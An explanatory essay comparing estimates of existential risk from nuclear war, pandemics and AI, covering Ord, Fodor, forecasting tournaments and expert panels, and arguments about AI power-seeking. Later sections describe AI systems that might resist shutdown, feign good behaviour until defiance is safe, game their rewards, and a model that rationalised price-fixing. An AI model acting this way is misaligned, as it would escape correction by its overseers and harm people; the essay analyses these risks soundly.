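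On nuclear war, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to New START, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. He thought stockpiles would probably grow. That weakens one of his reasons for a low estimate, which was that there was no known way for *current* arsenals to cause extinction. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field.

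Ord drew mixed lessons from Covid-19. Countries united against it for only a few months, health agencies did worse than he had expected, and governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous carried on much as before. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord also saw promise in cleaner indoor air and in sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown pathogen early. But AI might make it easier to build biological weapons.

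The leading AI systems of 2020 were trained to win games, but by 2024 they were language models. These were not inherently agents. Their training on human writing also gave them a great deal of information about human values, so the difficulty was now to make them act on those values. Ord thought their abilities might level off near the human level. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. Two of the reassuring points no longer hold, because developers have since turned language models into agents and the models' abilities have not levelled off.

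### Fodor's critique

Fodor disputes the estimates for the two largest named risks in the table. He lists five things that would all have to happen for an engineered pandemic to cause extinction, and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Condition | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| People become able to make it within a century | 10% |
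| Someone produces and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in every major country | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |
| All five | 0.0002% |

The result is 1 in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30. The first condition lowers the estimate the most. Fodor takes 7,000 people as the smallest population that could survive, so a pandemic would have to lead to the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity. Ebola, the deadliest comparable disease he knows of, kills around 90% of those infected. He also argues that biology involves trade-offs. In one experiment, researchers altered a bird flu virus until it spread between ferrets through the air, but none of the ferrets infected that way died.

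For AI, he multiplies the probabilities of four steps. He agrees with Ord that there is about a 50% chance this century of AI that can outperform people in essentially everything. He then gives a 10% chance to each of the other steps, which are that the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to do so, and that it either causes extinction or keeps control permanently. The product is 0.05%, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He justifies his low estimates by arguing that power depends on loyalty and cooperation as well as intelligence, that an AI need not pursue a goal without limit, and that its aims might change after it took over.

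Multiplying a long chain of probabilities easily produces a small number. Five steps at 10% each give 1 in 100,000, though no single step looks extreme. Ord and Fodor agree on the first AI step, so they disagree only about the later ones. Three steps of about 58% each would give Ord's 20%, while Fodor's three steps of 10% each give 0.1%. An about sixfold difference at each step thus becomes a 200-fold difference over three steps.

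The method is sound if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. Fodor says his are, but some look too low for that. A pathogen able to kill nearly everyone would almost by definition be hard to contain or treat, so the last two conditions partly repeat the first. Raising both from 10% to 50% makes the overall probability 25 times larger. Also raising the first from 1% to 10% brings it to 1 in 2,000, still far below Ord's estimate. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as several pathogens at once or a pandemic combined with a war.

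Fodor's 1% for the first condition is also open to challenge, because he infers the limits of biology largely from natural diseases. If Ord is right about natural selection, no natural process has ever pushed towards a pathogen that kills everyone. Fodor says his numbers should not be taken very seriously, but his method has the advantage that a reader can see which of them to dispute, which isn't possible with Ord's single estimate of 1 in 30.

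One reply to Fodor, that he estimates extinction while Ord estimates a broader class of outcomes, explains none of the gap on AI, because Fodor's last step there includes permanent domination. It explains a little of the gap on pandemics. Even if nine tenths of Ord's 1 in 30 came from collapse or dystopia, the remaining 1 in 300 for extinction would still be about 1,700 times Fodor's figure. Closing the gap completely would require more than 99.99% of Ord's pandemic risk to come from outcomes that leave survivors. That is hard to reconcile with his relative optimism about recovery, or with his emphasis on attackers who want to kill everyone.

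### How thin the evidence is

Two careful people can give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands because so few observations count against either estimate. In his 2025 review of possible causes of extinction, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains why robust probabilities are hard to get. Some catastrophes are so rare that there are few cases to study. Others, such as the loss of control over an advanced AI, have no precedent, so researchers must rely mainly on experts' judgement. When several dangers interact, the possibilities become too complex for researchers to assign likelihoods with confidence.

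The evidence on extinction risk is better for asteroids than for engineered pandemics or AI. Astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across and put the chance of an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000, but researchers still disagree about whether humanity would survive the largest ones. For engineered pandemics, the review cites only Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 and a 2017 paper that calls the likelihood of full extinction extremely low. For AI, it cites a survey of 2,778 researchers, in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. The survey measures how worried researchers are, which is at best indirect evidence of how dangerous AI is.

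ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that it is unclear how plausible nuclear war and pandemics are as causes of extinction, although both are harmful enough to justify strong efforts to prevent them. He thinks it reasonable to regard Ord's figures as partly guesswork. Ord's total is close to the 19% chance of extinction before 2100 from a 2008 expert survey, but those experts also made subjective judgements, so the agreement adds little support to Ord's estimate.

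People still often object that such numbers are made up. Harford (2026) does so mockingly in *The problem with P(doom)*, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Ord answers that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a book calling risks "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten. He also rejects the rule that a radical possibility should start with a tiny probability until someone proves otherwise. He says such a rule may protect science from false discoveries, but a person deciding what to do needs a realistic estimate.

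Ord accepts that this approach tends to give the highest estimates to the least familiar dangers, because there can be more evidence that a danger is rare when it has more precedent. In his table, those dangers are AI and engineered pandemics. A small amount of new evidence could also change their estimates the most.

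## The forecasting tournament of 2022 and the expert panel of 2026

Ord made his estimates alone. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know what a large group would conclude after studying the same dangers for months and defending their forecasts to people who disagreed. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary of the AI results gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which must be a mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions.

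Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that both groups might be wrong. He wanted a reference set of probabilities so that people arguing about policy could say how far their own estimates differ from it and why.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts on their own. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts so that the two sides could argue and revise their forecasts. The institute took its medians from the fourth and final stage. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. They also had to explain their reasons in writing, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

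An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards whoever turns out to be right. This doesn't work for a question about 2100, and if the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive to receive the reward. Shortly before the 2022 tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback comes too slowly and that early signs of who is on the right track are hard to find.

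For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. More accurate predictions of the others' answers earned a higher score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% but expects superforecasters to say 1% and experts to say 4%. If the two groups actually say 0.4% and 3%, the score depends on how close 1% is to 0.4% and 4% is to 3%, and the person's own 10% does not affect it.

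The hope is that people who are good at predicting what other careful people will conclude are also good at judging the danger itself. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are also more accurate over 80 years.

### What the participants predicted

The table gives median forecasts for 2100, using the institute's thresholds for catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive). "Experts" are specialists in the danger listed, except in the last row, which covers all dangers combined.

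| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its nuclear results, and the pathogen ones from Williams. The last row is from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

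The pathogen rows rest on less evidence than the others. The institute's funders worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill everyone might help an attacker, so the organisers kept these questions out of the main tournament. They asked them in surveys at the beginning and end instead, without discussion or written reasons. The pathogen figures in the table come from the second survey, which only 73 superforecasters and 7 biology experts answered. The nuclear medians come from 13 specialists and the AI medians from about 30.

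Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but they disagreed about the second. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The specialists' median estimates made pathogens nearly twice as likely as nuclear weapons, but those medians come from two different groups, one of seven people and one of thirteen, each judging a different risk. Williams reports that when the institute treated all the experts as one group, they too ranked biological risk below AI and nuclear weapons. Ord had estimated the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war. The tournament therefore supports his ranking of AI first much more than his ranking of pandemics second.

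The tournament also puts AI risk closer to nuclear risk than Ord does. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while in the tournament the ratio is about five for both superforecasters and specialists. Hadshar is therefore mistaken in writing that Ord and the superforecasters agree on this ratio.

The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from each named danger add up to less than half of their 1% estimate for extinction from any cause. Medians of separate questions do not have to add up, so this gap proves little by itself. Part of it may allow for dangers that nobody asked about, as the rows for unforeseen and "other" dangers do in Ord's table. If so, the gap, like those rows, supports broad remedies such as better institutions.

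### From catastrophe to extinction

Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how often a group expected a catastrophe to leave almost no survivors. The estimate is rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

The chance that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to extinction is about 2% by the superforecasters' estimates and 7% by the specialists'. The superforecasters' figure matches Ord's for the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential. For AI, the figures are about 18% and 25%, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. For engineered pathogens, they are about 1% and 33%. Someone who cares mostly about extinction needs to know both how likely a catastrophe is and how likely it is to lead to extinction. There is no historical case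 from which to estimate the second probability.

#### Nuclear weapons

Much of the dispute about nuclear war was over nuclear winter. The specialists' estimate for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was seven times as high. To the institute, this suggested that the groups disagreed more about the effects of a war than about its likelihood. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Sceptics about extinction pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has a reason to bomb remote Pacific islands.

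The likelihood of war was hard to estimate too. Most participants started from a base rate of zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted those bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more. Participants with higher forecasts gave more weight to Cold War near misses, but they had to guess how close each had come to war.

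#### Pathogens

The hundredfold gap on extinction from engineered pathogens is harder to explain, because the two groups gave similar answers about how a release might happen. The biology experts expected 3.4 uses of biological weapons by 2050 that each kill over 1,000 people, and superforecasters expected two. For attacks that kill over 100,000, the experts' median was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their forecasts of these events with their forecasts of extinction. The experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

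Between the two surveys, superforecasters lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten, while the experts slightly raised theirs, so the groups did not converge. Williams notes that the same is true among only the people who answered both surveys.

#### Artificial intelligence

Participants who doubted that AI could cause extinction mostly cited the practical difficulty of killing everyone. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI system would gain little from the effort of killing them, and that people would fight back. Those who were worried replied that a capable system could choose among many means, including pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once. They added that it might kill people to prevent them from switching it off, or use up resources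 they need to live.

The argument about remote survivors is a reason to doubt extinction, but not a permanent loss of control, which Ord also counts as an existential catastrophe. Even so, a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a broader question would not have brought the two sides closer. It asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts, gave 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute had picked people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap is unsurprising, but the sceptics evidently did not think that AI was likely to take over and leave survivors.

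Doubt about whether AI will become powerful also doesn't fully explain the gap between the two groups. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even on this assumption, then, the superforecasters' estimate was a sixth of the experts'. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the gap was smaller, with superforecasters at 3% and experts at 7%. Superforecasters seem to have expected much of the danger after 2100, outside the period that the tournament covered.

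### How they would divide the money

The institute also asked the participants how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, how to divide the time of 100 new researchers, and how to divide $50 billion if nobody were already spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

Both groups gave AI the largest share on the first two questions. They also gave it the largest share of the $50 billion, except that superforecasters at the end of the tournament gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Even where AI came first, its share of the $50 billion was smaller than its share of the extra money or researchers.

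Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded. This fits the difference between how they allocated the next dollar and the ideal budget, because in 2022 governments already spent a great deal on nuclear weapons policy and few people worked on AI safety. On this reading, neglectedness mattered more than probability, since both groups gave AI the most extra money even though the experts thought extinction from AI eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

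The superforecasters' medians can justify putting either AI or nuclear weapons first for the $50 billion. Suppose one counts only deaths in this century, as a share of the people alive. The two then do equal expected harm if catastrophes short of extinction kill about 14% of people on average. If the average is higher, nuclear weapons come first. A longtermist, who looks mainly at extinction, would put AI first by a factor of five.

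The allocations are weaker evidence than the forecasts because the organisers had no way to score them and participants did not have to say how much risk they thought the money would remove. As Williams points out, in their forecasts participants gave their overall expectation and had to guess which policies governments would adopt. They did not forecast how much the risk would fall if, say, states cut their arsenals or laboratories screened orders for DNA. The tournament therefore helps to estimate the probability in the value-per-dollar formula but is little help in estimating the fraction removed.

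### Who took part, and why few changed their minds

The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through the Effective Altruism Forum, and about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In reply to a reader's question, the institute said its biology experts were probably more worried about catastrophes than people at an ordinary health security conference. The experts had often chosen their work because they thought the danger was large, so some of the gap between their medians and the superforecasters' may reflect that choice rather than a difference in knowledge.

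Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. These are separate technical subjects, so participants' general views about the world's fragility probably influenced all three estimates. This influence matters less for the ranking of the risks than for their absolute levels, since raising every estimate by the same factor leaves the order unchanged.

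Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument, although participants stood to gain by sharing their best arguments. The researchers would find this puzzling if people had sifted the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

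In the discussion of the institute's announcement, some participants gave less flattering explanations for the lack of agreement. During the tournament they had argued in comment threads with about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten much of his own reasoning. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The final nuclear medians include 73 of the 80 experts, so they apparently include people who had already left and could no longer be persuaded. The lack of agreement is thus a weak reason to think that the question has no answer, since better conversations might have brought people closer together.

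In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every danger, which seems to favour the sceptics. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. However, the top fifth of AI experts contained only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so a high score may show that someone knows the circle well.

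The wording of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, since experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This seems likely, but nobody tested it in the tournament. Even a tenfold shift would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI.

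### The accuracy check of 2025

By mid-2025, some of the short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 38 of these out of 172 questions in all, presumably treating each date as a separate question. It published the results in September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

AI had advanced much faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened. Three of the tests measure language models on competition mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY).

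| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. That surprise was still large, and larger for the superforecasters. Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

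Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

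Two mechanical methods, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, were at least as accurate as the typical participant. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecast, and there is weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, but not that it beat continuing the trend. This is a reason to prefer the tournament's medians to any one participant's estimate, but a weaker reason to trust them about dangers that have no trend to continue.

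Accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-run dangers. This weakens the argument from reciprocal scores, because on this evidence the sceptics who were good at predicting other people's forecasts were not better at predicting the world. It also does not show that the worried group was right. The institute had already found that the people who disagreed most about AI risk agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-range indicators, so such questions could hardly show which side was more accurate.

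The check matters to the ranking of the four causes mainly as evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who relied on the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate has a reason to raise it, because part of the superforecasters' doubt was about progress that has since happened. The benchmark results are not direct evidence of whether powerful systems would kill people. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

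### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its superforecasters have recently moved towards the experts. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

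Events seem to have changed opinions where argument failed to in 2022, although the panel's members are not the same people. AI may still be progressing faster than the panel expects. Experts in this survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

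The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate figures for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in 2022.

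| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about five percentage points for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the remainder is also about five points, if we treat the medians as one person's views. The experts thus seem to expect faster progress to increase the danger from AI without much changing the other dangers. But many of the panel's specialists work on AI, and their views on nuclear war or pandemics deserve no special weight.

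The shares also depend on what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe "directly". Some panelists found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI because they thought it was so entangled with every other danger, while others thought the remaining dangers were substantial on their own. If someone started a pandemic with an AI system's help, one panelist might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one. A funder therefore cannot decide between AI safety and biosecurity from these shares alone.

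Each column assumes a particular speed of AI progress, so neither is an overall forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier survey in which the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress by 2030, 28% to slow progress, and the rest to a scenario in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, these weights put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 4% to 8%. A reader has disputed whether the institute can treat these weights as probabilities, and the weights date from 2025, before the panel raised its expectations of AI.

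Even the 10% for rapid progress is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 with no assumption about progress. The tournament recruited many people from existential-risk circles, whereas the panel draws on a wider range of professions, so the comparison is better evidence that an expert median depends on which experts are asked than that experts have become less worried. Panelists also differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

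These figures are for catastrophe, which matters less to longtermists than extinction. If a quarter of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, as the AI experts' medians of 2022 imply, the 2% and 10% would correspond to extinction risks of 0.5% and 2.5%. Both are above the superforecasters' 0.38% from the tournament and far below Ord's 10% for the wider class of existential catastrophes.

The superforecasters thought much smaller disasters slightly more likely than the experts did. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Some thought such events would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This may partly explain why people can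 expect serious accidents and still give a low probability of catastrophe.

The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which grades countries on how democratic they are, classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assumptions about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

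This forecast is the closest the panel came to addressing extreme power concentration, which is second on 80,000 Hours' list. But a country can become authoritarian and later recover, as several have, and nobody on the panel gave a probability for a regime that lasts indefinitely. The forecast gives some support to the view that rapid AI progress would strain democratic institutions, which would make reform more urgent and perhaps harder.

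## AI safety research

Public estimates of the danger from AI differ even more than those in the 2022 tournament. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of disaster at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives 10–20% and calls all such numbers gut feelings. Their reputations don't show whose estimate is right, so it is better to examine where the argument behind the high estimates could fail.

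### Why a capable system might seek power

The argument has four parts: capable systems may come soon, they may acquire goals their developers did not intend, they may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and people may be unable to correct them afterwards.

Recent progress is the main reason to expect such systems soon. In mid-2023 the best models did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions. Since early 2025 many have beaten human experts, according to Qureshi's 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026). Progress might also become self-reinforcing. Developers can run as many copies of a system as their hardware allows, and if the copies can do AI research, each generation of systems helps build the next.

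Models can acquire unintended goals because developers do not write the goals in directly. They reward behaviour they can measure, and the measure may differ from what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives several examples, although he doubts that they support the wider argument. One system, rewarded for having as few dry tomato plants as possible in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to pursue the keys themselves. Where there were plenty, it collected them and ignored the chests.

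Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system cannot pursue its goal after someone has switched it off, or after its developers have given it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. Money, computing power and information help with most goals too. If this is right, one can predict that a system will seek power without knowing its ultimate goal.

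Power-seeking AI differs from an ordinary accident because it would be harder to correct. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would try to stop the people correcting it, as Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The system might also behave well for a long time after release, because open defiance would not yet be worth the risk of detection.

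Carlsmith is cautious about the comparison with other species that Ord relies on. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy. He divided its argument into six steps about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

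| Step | What has to be true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would achieve, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
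| Harmful power-seeking | Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 14% is the chance of an AI failure that causes more than $1 trillion in damage. That threshold is only about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Hadshar compares his 14% with the tournament's forecasts that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, which would be a far worse event.

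Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40%, even though he expects a fully aligned system to be very hard to build, because developers may need only a system that does not seek power in the situations it encounters. He thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. He also expects warnings from smaller failures in weaker systems before any trillion-dollar failure, which would then happen only if people had not responded adequately to those warnings. He gives disempowerment 40% because a society that had suffered damage on that scale might still respond effectively.

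In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the six steps, but the table below shows how easily the total can reach that level.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Feasibility is certain | 7.9% |
| Feasibility and incentives are both certain | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
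| Alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment falls from 40% to 4% | 0.5% |

Companies already sell AI agents and compete to improve them, so someone revising the estimate in late 2026 could reasonably set the first two steps close to 100%, which would nearly double the result. The catastrophe step is already at 95%, so raising it would add little. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment could each raise the total by a factor of 2.5 at most, but either could also lower it to nearly zero.

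The order of the causes also depends on these two steps. With the other figures unchanged, Carlsmith's total falls below Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics if the probability for alignment difficulty is below about 26%, and below Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war only if it is below 0.8%. On Ord's figures, a moderate optimist about alignment could therefore put pandemics first, but only an extreme optimist could put nuclear war above AI.

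Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he puts low and high values into every step, he gets a range from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He adds that most of the people he talks to about AI, including his friends and colleagues, already worry about it.

Carlsmith's chain of steps, like Fodor's, may understate the risk, according to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The review argues that Carlsmith should have asked what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of what it takes for a catastrophe to happen. Safety may also require several steps. If it required a technical solution, adoption by every major developer and lasting enforcement, each with an 80% chance, the chance of safety would be only 51%. Carlsmith tried to guard against such effects by reducing his argument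 to three steps, of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he had already grown used to the original figures, so the agreement is weak support for his estimate.

### From useful power to a takeover

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks this falls far short of what Carlsmith's argument needs. An agent that would benefit from power may still not pursue it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, very few people who want a salary want to rule the world, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control.

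A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but harmless, so the power-seeking argument needs systems whose goals are badly wrong. The system with the bucket and the one with the keys were very simple, and Thorstad argues that modern language models are much better at understanding what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

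A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business exercise, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Thorstad's test shows that models understand the moral objection, but Carlsmith's argument is about whether they act on it.

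#### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. They define the power of a state *s*, roughly, as how well a system starting there could do on average across the goals it might have:

**power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))**

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward from now on if the system makes the best possible choices. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the system can still influence, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

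Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power for "most" goals. "Most" here means that, for any goal, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the possible states favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. A switched-off system has one option, which is to stay off. If a system can reach ten lasting outcomes, each with a different reward, and being off is one of them, a random shuffle makes being off the best outcome one time in ten.

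Thorstad raises three objections. One is that avoiding shutdown is far short of disempowering humanity, and a system might keep its options open for a harmless aim such as saving the whales. Another is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, in which developers add a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If systems would go there, developers could easily avert the danger by adding Dreamland. If they would not, because its states are so alike, then the number of options is a poor guide to whether systems will resist shutdown.

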